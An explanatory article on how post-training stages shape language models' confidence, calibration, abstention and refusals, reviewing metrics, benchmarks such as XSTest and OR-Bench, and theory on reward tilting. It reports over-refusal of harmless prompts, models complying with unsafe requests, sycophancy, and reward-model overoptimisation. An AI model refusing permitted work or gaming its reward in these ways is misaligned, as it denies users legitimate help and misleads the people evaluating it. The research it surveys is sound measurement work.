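# How post-training shapes the confidence, refusals and other psychological-looking behaviour of language models

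## Training stages, and how confidence and refusal are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers who want an assistant such as ChatGPT train the network in two steps. They first train it to predict an enormous body of writing, mostly from web pages, which produces a base model. They then train it further on sample conversations, human preferences between responses, and problems with checkable answers. This second step is called post-training, and it produces a post-trained model. Researchers suspect that post-training does more than make models useful. Post-trained models tend to write in an assured tone, state confidence percentages higher than their accuracy, refuse some harmless requests, and side with the user at the expense of accuracy or candour, which is called sycophancy. It is harder to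 establish whether post-training causes these habits, and which part of it is responsible, than to show that the habits exist.

In the lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked the base version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, why the sky is blue. He first put the question at the end of a prompt written as a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable assistant, with a few exchanges already filled in. The model answered that the sky looks blue because of Rayleigh scattering, then wrote the human's next question as well. When Karpathy entered the question alone, the same model produced only more questions. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 answers the question and stops, without needing a staged conversation in the prompt.

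So the base model already had the knowledge, and post-training changed how the model responds to a bare question. The base model's responses also vary between runs, which matters for measurement. When asked what two plus two is, it gave an answer and then drifted into philosophy. When asked again in the same words, it produced different text, because the software picks each piece of text at random according to the computed probabilities.

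### What each stage rewards

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277. In pretraining, the network takes in a window of real text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is then adjusted slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In Karpathy's illustration, one adjustment raises that token's probability from 3% to perhaps 4%. Llama 3.1 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%. Pretraining therefore rewards assigning high probability to the tokens that actually come next, and heavily penalises near-certain wrong guesses.

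Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same algorithm as pretraining but replaces the web pages with conversations, each containing a response for the model to imitate. In the early versions, human labellers wrote these responses, following company instructions that could run to hundreds of pages and essentially asked them to be helpful, truthful and harmless. By the time of Karpathy's lecture, language models were drafting most of the responses and people were editing them. The network still receives each conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template, a set of markers that differs between developers, shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT trains the model to match the sample responses, including their tone.

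Many requests have no single right response, but people can still say which of two responses they prefer. Preference optimisation trains a model on these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how human raters would score a response, then adjust the assistant until its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both methods reinforce whatever the raters preferred, regardless of why they preferred it. Karpathy warns that the reward model in RLHF only approximates human preference, and that training for long enough will produce responses that score highly without being any good, so developers have to stop early.

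Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, the program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever text led to a correct result. Because nobody has to write an example solution, the model can learn methods that no labeller would have written down. In the simplest form of RLVR, a correct answer earns one point and any other response, including "I don't know", earns zero.

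The order of the stages varies. Karpathy's lecture puts RLVR before RLHF, and developers mix and repeat the stages. Because post-training combines several stages, a researcher who has only the base model and the finished assistant can see that post-training changed the model, but not which stage changed it. To separate the effects of the stages, the researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved between stages.

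### The phrase "LLM psychology"

Some researchers took up psychological language for this work partly because a model can be saved and rerun. A psychologist cannot keep a copy of a patient from before a formative experience and put the same question to both. In December 2023, *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, 2023) proposed exploring the cognition of language models from the top down, through their behaviour, and compared this to the study of animals. The essay was part of a series on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The series introduction, *Large Language Model Psychology*, presented "LLM psychology" as a new research agenda and said it aimed to draw attention to the approach and suggest avenues for research, not to build rigorous foundations.

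Karpathy used the same phrase more narrowly in February 2025. After explaining how developers build an assistant, Karpathy turned to "LLM psychology, as I like to call it", and described it as "the emergent cognitive effects of the training pipeline". The forum series had used the phrase for a method, whereas Karpathy's description includes a causal claim, that the pipeline produces the effects. Karpathy has since used the phrase more loosely. In June 2025 Willison (2025) quoted a post by Karpathy in which "LLM psychology" is the intuition that helps people write good prompts. People disagree about how far psychological words suit a language model, but one can test the causal claim without settling that dispute, provided the behaviours are defined without relying on those words.

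### Sounding sure, being too sure, and declining

In his first example, Karpathy asked Falcon 7B, an old post-trained model, about an invented person named Orson Kovats. Over three attempts, the model gave three different answers: a science-fiction author, a character in a 1950s television show, and a former minor-league baseball player. Each answer had a confident tone, meaning that it was stated flatly, without hedges (wording that marks uncertainty, such as "I think" or "possibly"). Karpathy's explanation is that labellers who answer "who is" questions either know the person or look them up, so their sample answers all sound sure, and the model copies that tone along with the format. This is plausible, but Karpathy offers it in the lecture as a mental model, without experimental evidence.

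Overconfidence is confidence in excess of accuracy, so it can only be measured over many answers. A model that says it is "about 70% sure" of each of a hundred answers and gets forty of them right is overconfident, however modest it sounds. If a model states everything flatly and is nearly always right, it has a confident tone but very little overconfidence. People who complain that chatbots are overconfident often mean their tone, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

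Models also decline to answer for two different reasons. A model refuses a request when it has been trained to treat it as harmful or forbidden, and abstains from a question when it doesn't know the answer. The wording can be nearly identical ("I'm sorry, but I can't..."), and even experts' terms overlap. Karpathy, for example, calls abstention a "knowledge-based refusal". But developers train the two separately. To teach Llama 3 models to abstain, Meta had a language model write factual questions from documents in the training data, asked the Llama model each question several times, and compared its replies with the known answer. If the model kept getting a question wrong, Meta added a conversation to the training set in which the assistant says that it doesn't know. This procedure doesn't deal with harmful requests, and a model could abstain well but refuse badly. Refusing a harmless request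 is called over-refusal.

### Three readings of confidence

To find overconfidence a researcher needs a number for confidence, and there are three usual ways to get one.

The first measure of confidence uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Long answers get low probabilities regardless of their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead (here about 0.85). Token probability works best when the entire answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice test with options A to D, and works poorly for free text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the capital of France. "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence are the same answer, but the probability is split among them, and it is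 unclear how to recombine it.

Sampling many replies avoids the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and group the replies that mean the same thing. If 14 of 20 replies were reduced to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris would be 70%. This takes twenty runs instead of one. As *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out in its survey of the methods, agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time.

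Confidence can also be measured by asking the model to state it, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". This is called verbalised confidence. It is available for any model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities are hidden, but how it relates to anything inside the network is an open question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible explanations. The stated figure may be a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer, or the network may separately assess how well the answer fits the question. If the figure were only a readout, stated and token confidence should rank a model's answers in much the same order.

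Researchers sometimes add hedging as a fourth signal of confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) maps each of a model's hedges to a distribution of confidence levels and compares the result with token probability, repeated samples and stated percentages. Users see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, so hedges and stated percentages matter in practice.

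The signals disagree a good deal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on five models from the Qwen2.5 family, using factual questions and mathematics problems, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Verbalised confidence had almost no correlation with the other signals (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). The researchers asked for it in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The correlations between formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, all below the 0.60 the researchers had required. In 13,121 of 15,000 cases the model gave a number of 90 or more, and in 26.8% of those cases it passed on the same question when allowed to.

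Token probability can be measured without asking a model for its confidence, but it also depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five post-trained models on four question sets, fixing each model's answer and computing its probability after different text. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Measured after the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but measured after the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. The two measurements also ranked the answers differently, so a simple rescaling would not reconcile them. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and even prompts that never mentioned confidence could give conflicting results.

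This shift complicates comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. Kim and Kang found it weaker in base models, so the choice of prompt alone can widen or narrow the apparent effect of post-training. Showing that post-training damages verbalised confidence also requires a usable measurement from the base model, which may not exist. Ghosh and colleagues planned such a comparison at the 7-billion-parameter size, but the base model used practically only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", so their protocol required them to exclude the data.

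### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

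ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 75%, a gap of 0.15 from the stated confidence. In the second group accuracy is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE would also be 0.09 if the model had been underconfident in the first group, stating 60% confidence and getting 75% right. To tell overconfidence from underconfidence, one has to look at the groups themselves or plot accuracy against confidence, where overconfident groups fall below the diagonal. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, a choice that papers rarely justify.

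A more serious weakness is that a model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC uses only the ranking of confidence levels, so it does not measure whether those levels match accuracy. If post-training added the same amount to every confidence level, ECE would change but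 AUROC would not.

The Brier score, which responds to both faults, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Forecasters value it because only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. However, it does not always favour the more informative model. Here are the 100 answers from the worked example with three sets of confidences: the original ones, a corrected version in which 90% becomes 75%, and a constant 69%, which is the overall accuracy.

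| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| always 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

The constant beats the original figures on the Brier score as well as on ECE, although it cannot distinguish likelier answers from less likely ones. The Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the questions (0.214 here), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.0135 for the original figures), minus resolution, which measures how well the figures separate likelier answers from less likely ones (0.0054). The original figures lose more through exaggeration than they gain through resolution, but they would beat the constant if the exaggeration were corrected.

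Real models show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues had all the signals for 842 questions, of which the models answered only 28% correctly. Recalibrated verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070), but it stayed near the models' average accuracy and, in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, never rose above 50%. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

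A claim that post-training "hurts calibration" can therefore mean either that confidence rose for all answers, which a simple correction would fix, or that the model lost some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones, which no correction can restore. ECE alone does not distinguish the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results of any kind, not even ECE. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023 but not for its later releases.

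### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous, because ordinary harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such requests written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless request can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use a figure of speech, and some name an acceptable target for harm, such as weeds or a fish for dinner. Others place violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, ask about a historical atrocity, or request private details of a fictional character. All are single questions in English, and a model that understood the whole sentence would have no reason to refuse any of them.

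If a test contains only safe prompts, a model that complies with everything gets a perfect score. Röttger and colleagues therefore added 200 unsafe prompts, which they made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". An early post-trained model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with most of the unsafe ones, including requests for drug recipes and self-harm instructions. Meta's Llama 2 refused nearly every unsafe prompt, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partly refused another 21.6%.

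The Llama 2 figures come from a model running with Meta's original system prompt, a block of standing instructions that is placed before the conversation and that an operator can delete. When Röttger and colleagues removed it, leaving the weights unchanged, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. More than half of what looked like an effect of safety training therefore came from the system prompt, so a comparison of two checkpoints means little unless both use the same one.

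XSTest is small, and within a year strong models answered nearly all of it. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the method. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote toxic requests in ten categories and then rewrote each one into five harmless requests likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The result was 80,000 prompts, with 600 toxic ones as the control. Compared with expert labels, the vote accepted 96% of the safe prompts but also 16% of the toxic ones. The researchers estimate that this leaves the finished set about 1.8% toxic, so a model loses marks for correctly refusing those prompts.

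Most researchers use the benchmark's hard subset, around 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This makes testing efficient, but because the prompts were chosen for being refused, a 40% refusal rate on them is a poor guide to how often users encounter refusals.

The controls matter most when researchers ask whether making a model safer necessarily makes it refuse more harmless prompts. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, which suggests a tradeoff. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which suggests no relation. Cui and colleagues count refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas count replies with unsafe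 content, so a model that gives a harmless, sensible reply to a toxic prompt does badly on the first measure and well on the second. The studies also cover different mixes of models, and the newer one includes some that both over-refuse and comply with harmful requests. Airavata, a small model for Hindi, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen2.5-7B was below 1% on both. At the least, a model's refusal rate alone is not enough to establish whether it is safe.

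The simplest way to identify refusals is to have a program search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In the XSTest study, this method classified GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry to hear about the hamster. It put GPT-4's refusal rate on safe prompts at 13.2%, while human annotators found 8.4%, even counting partial refusals. It undercounted the Mistral model's refusals of unsafe prompts, giving a rate of 7.5% where the annotators found 36%.

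The accuracy of phrase matching depends on how the tested models word their replies. Cui and colleagues found that its results were within about 2.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge's on the two models they report. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which used 200 replies from 32 models, phrase matching was 77.5% accurate and missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators identified. Most of the missed refusals were indirect. A model fine-tuned to recognise refusals was 90% accurate on the same replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller difference between the two methods. A trained classifier called WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Those figures cover only the replies on which the annotators agreed with one another. Over the full set, WildGuard's agreement was 89.5%.

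People also find borderline replies hard to classify. Röttger and colleagues needed a category for replies that refuse and then comply, such as one that declines to discuss killing time at an airport and then lists pleasant ways to do it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Whether a study counts partial refusals as refusals or as compliance can change its reported refusal rate by several percentage points, even if the models stay the same.

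A language model used as a judge may have been through safety training itself, and may decline to judge some replies. In the XSTest study, GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the Mistral model's worst replies. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes one judge model that declined a quarter of the items in a relevance-rating task, while another, given identical prompts, declined none. The missing verdicts cluster on sensitive material, so dropping them skews the result. A classifier of harmful content cannot replace the judge model because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, it will correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as safe and so miss the over-refusal. The same paper notes that base models do not reliably produce the stock phrases that phrase matching looks for. A study that counts those phrases before and after post-training could therefore record a rise in refusals where the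 base model had already been declining in other words.

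## What the training objectives predict about confidence

The stages of training have different objectives, so they should affect a model's confidence differently. Text prediction gives good reason to expect calibration, but reward maximisation does not, and under some conditions it should push confidence above accuracy.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Suppose that, on many questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether the top answer is right, the average pretraining penalty is 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3), or about 0.696. At 60% confidence it would be 0.673, the lowest penalty possible with a single confidence level for all these questions. The model can make this correction without new facts, by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by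 the same factor, here about 0.64, and rescaling so that the total is 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues use this 70/60 example to explain why base models should be calibrated. Training reduces the loss, and correcting this miscalibration would be an easy way to reduce it further, so training should already have made the correction.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this exactly. Their result holds for any rule that groups responses into answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It concerns corrections that raise or lower the probability of a model's top answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such correction would reduce its average loss on the test questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. They also prove an approximate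 version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these corrections could reduce its loss only slightly.

The reason lies in the slope of the loss. If one multiplies the top answer's probability by a factor *s* and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the slope at *s* = 1 equals average confidence minus accuracy. Whenever the two differ, moving confidence slightly towards accuracy would therefore reduce the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation for a weaker kind of calibration, which compares the model with its training text at a single probability threshold. The paper points out that a model could pass this test by giving every string the same probability, without having learned anything about language. A model can thus be calibrated in this sense and have no resolution at all, like the constant 69% in the earlier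 worked example.

The theorem doesn't prove that real models are locally loss-optimal, so it doesn't prove that they are calibrated. To argue that they are locally loss-optimal, Nakkiran and colleagues informally assume that if a model could easily learn a correction through a little extra training, pretraining has already taught it. They consider this plausible because it allows a model to be far from the best possible predictor, as long as the remaining improvements are hard to learn. Earlier theoretical work partly supports the assumption by showing that if small networks can express a set of corrections, those corrections would barely reduce the loss of slightly larger networks already trained to the lowest loss they can reach.

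How easy a correction is depends on the question. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its first token, before any answer has appeared. It therefore needs an internal estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the response, a small additional circuit can make the correction. It is plausible that a model has these estimates when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausible for a long mathematics problem, where the final answer depends on working it has not yet written. They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it answers directly, but not when it reasons at length first.

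Calibration also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because training a model to predict what people write rewards it for reproducing their mistakes.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument covers it too, at least for questions like those in the sample conversations. DPO, RLHF and RLVR minimise other losses, for which a zero slope doesn't mean that confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have "no reason to expect calibration" after these methods, but add that their theory doesn't rule it out. Their measurements mostly fit this division between SFT and the other methods. But the theory doesn't predict whether a model trained with those other methods will be overconfident, underconfident or calibrated by luck.

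The theorem also applies only to confidence measured by sampling answers, not to stated percentages or tone. Falcon 7B's answers about Orson Kovats all sounded sure but disagreed with one another, so repeated sampling would have shown low confidence. SFT could in principle give a model an assured tone while leaving the spread of its answers calibrated.

### How reward maximisation shifts probabilities

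To predict overconfidence, one needs to know what reward training does to the probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state the usual RLHF objective. Training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point, normally the SFT checkpoint. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps responses varied, so that the model doesn't produce only a few high-scoring ones.

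This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that no other distribution does as well. In the notation used here, the objective for any candidate distribution equals a constant minus β times the candidate's KL divergence from the tilted one. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the tilted distribution wins. (Some papers, including that one, write 1/β where Rafailov and colleagues write β.)

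Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to questions of one kind that it can't usefully tell apart. These are also the answers' chances of being right, so the model starts out calibrated. A correct answer earns one point, so the expected rewards are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are exp(2.4), exp(1.2) and exp(0.4), or about 11.0, 3.3 and 1.5. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives 6.61, 1.00 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum gives 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. The model now gives answer A 85% of the time, but A is still right only 60% of the time.

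The reward favours this change because it produces more correct answers. If one samples a single answer per question, the share that are right rises from 46% to 55%, as the model gives its weaker answers less often. The text-prediction loss on the same questions gets worse, from 0.90 to 1.11. How far the shift goes depends on β:

| β | Probability of A | Chance that A is right | Sampled answers that are right |
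|---|---|---|---|
| before reward training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 59% |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same two limits in general form. A strong enough penalty leaves the starting model unchanged, and with no penalty the solution simply maximises reward.

The example assumes that accuracy stays fixed. If training also taught the model to recognise which of these questions have A as their answer, accuracy would rise along with confidence, and the gap between them would be smaller or might not appear. A model that began underconfident could end up better calibrated.

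The formula also implies that rescaling could restore calibration when there are only two possible answers and their rewards equal their chances of being right. In that case, tilting adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of an answer whose probability was p, so answers that started with higher confidence still have higher confidence afterwards. ECE would get worse while AUROC stayed the same. With a very small β, this no longer holds in practice, because every confidence ends up so close to 100% that twenty samples, or even a thousand, would not show the differences.

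In RLHF the reward is a prediction of what raters like, which may have little to do with the chance that a response is right. The formula shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. If the reward model scored A, B and C equally, their probabilities wouldn't change, because only differences in reward affect them. If it gave higher scores to hedged answers, training would make hedging more common. So overconfidence after RLHF depends on what the reward model has learned to score highly, as well as on the objective.

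The amplification can be large. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, which has the same objective as RLHF, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. In that model, the odds that raters prefer one response to another are exp(difference in reward). Tilting therefore multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by those odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters prefer one response 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and with β = 0.1 the ratio is multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Two responses that started out equally likely end at roughly 98% and 2%, even though raters preferred the second 40% of the time.

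*CARE-RFT* (2026) proposes a different penalty for this reason. Under the ordinary penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability has no fixed upper limit and keeps growing with the reward. The alternative restrains increases in probability more firmly and still resists unwarranted decreases. The paper attributes its models' retention of the base model's calibration to this change.

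All of this describes the ideal solution, which an actual training run may not reach. If developers stop a run early, it will usually have shifted the probabilities less than the formula implies.

### Whether a correctness reward forces overconfidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical claim, that overconfidence under RLVR is "a structural consequence" of rewarding whole responses for being correct. The paper supports this with two propositions, which need to be checked separately.

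The proposition on mode collapse concerns a single prompt. Only correct responses earn a point, so the expected reward is their total probability. Ma and colleagues state that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal solution puts all the probability on one correct response. They argue that this is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, and that such problems have their optimum at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. Here, each corner is a distribution that puts all the probability on one response.

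A linear programme always has an optimum at a corner, but it can have others elsewhere. Suppose a model gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Moving all the probability to the first correct response, which is a corner, earns an expected reward of 1, but so does splitting it evenly between the two correct responses or dividing it 90 to 10. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses does equally well, and their proof there covers only optima at corners. Collapse is therefore one possible outcome of maximising accuracy, but the objective doesn't favour it.

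Even a slight penalty for moving away from the starting model would lead to a different outcome. Under the tilting formula, all correct responses have the same reward and so get the same multiplier, which preserves their relative proportions. In the example, they would end near 0.75 and 0.25, however small β became. Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their own runs, so the training algorithm and chance determine which optimum the model reaches.

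The algorithm seems to matter. Ma and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of partly random outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made these predictions overconfident, whereas two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation made its predictions well calibrated too. At least on tasks like these, then, knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict that it will be overconfident.

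More fundamentally, collapse does not by itself imply overconfidence. At the optimum of this objective every response is correct, so a model that has collapsed onto one response per question is 100% confident and 100% accurate, which is perfect calibration. Overconfidence can appear only on questions the model still gets wrong, and only if the sharpened behaviour carries over to them.

Ma and colleagues argue that high confidence will carry over to some wrong responses, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its input, while correctness does not. They reason that near a prompt with an extremely confident response there must be other inputs with nearly the same confidence, and that the response to some of them will be wrong. Continuity does guarantee a neighbourhood of inputs with similar confidence, but it does not determine how large that neighbourhood is. Because prompts are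 made of discrete tokens, it might contain no other real question. The carry-over is a reasonable conjecture about how networks generalise, but the paper asserts it without proof.

The A, B and C example is a better argument for their conclusion. The model responds in the same way to all questions of a kind, including the 40% for which A is wrong, so the carry-over follows from the setup. A has the highest expected reward, and without a penalty the only optimal policy is to always answer A. Overconfidence then results from limited knowledge combined with reward maximisation. It should be worst on questions that the model can't tell apart, and should shrink where training teaches the model to find the right answer.

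The other proposition, on gradient conflict, is about correcting overconfidence. Ma and colleagues assign each response a confidence between 0 and 1 and define the model's confidence as the average. They assume that the model is overconfident and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the training direction that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration. Because the proposition assumes overconfidence, it can't explain where overconfidence comes from.

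Another limitation of the derivation is that it holds accuracy fixed when working out how to reduce calibration error, which depends on both confidence and accuracy. For example, suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and confidence is 0.9 for the correct responses and 0.7 for the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If training raises the correct share to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82 and the gap falls to 0.22. More generally, as long as each response keeps its own confidence, moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

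Training a model's confidence can still conflict with training it to be correct, in a narrower way. If the model's confidence is trained towards a fixed target, the model can reach it by giving its high-confidence responses less often, and those responses are more likely to be correct. This is a good reason to be careful about combining the two objectives. However, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that some rewards that combine correctness and stated confidence are highest when a model is calibrated and as accurate as it can be, so the two goals are compatible in principle.

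For RLVR to widen the gap, confidence in individual responses has to rise faster than accuracy. Token probability can rise this way because reinforcing a response makes its tokens more probable, and confidence did climb in Ma and colleagues' training runs. The reward doesn't push verbalised confidence up in the same way. Tan and colleagues' analysis implies that, under a correctness-only reward, a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it reports 5% or 95% confidence. If stated percentages do become inflated during RLVR, the cause must be something other than high figures being rewarded directly, such as habits left by earlier training stages or a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network.

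### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that matches the distribution of its training text, and is calibrated in that sense, must make some errors, because no pattern in the text would let it work out facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A system could avoid such errors by answering only from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would no longer be calibrated in the pretraining sense. A post-trained model can therefore depart from the base model's calibration because it has learned to abstain, which is an improvement.

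Post-training could in principle remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues ask why confident errors survive it. They attribute this to the way people score models. Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even for a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues show formally that abstaining is never optimal under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof is trivial, and it also applies to models that reason at length or search the web, whenever they are still uncertain afterwards.

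If each error instead loses 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and abstaining is much better. In general, if the penalty is t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, evidently a slip), and 90% to a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school examinations do. Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on which penalty is assumed, so neither way of answering is the correct one.

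The incentive is widespread. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

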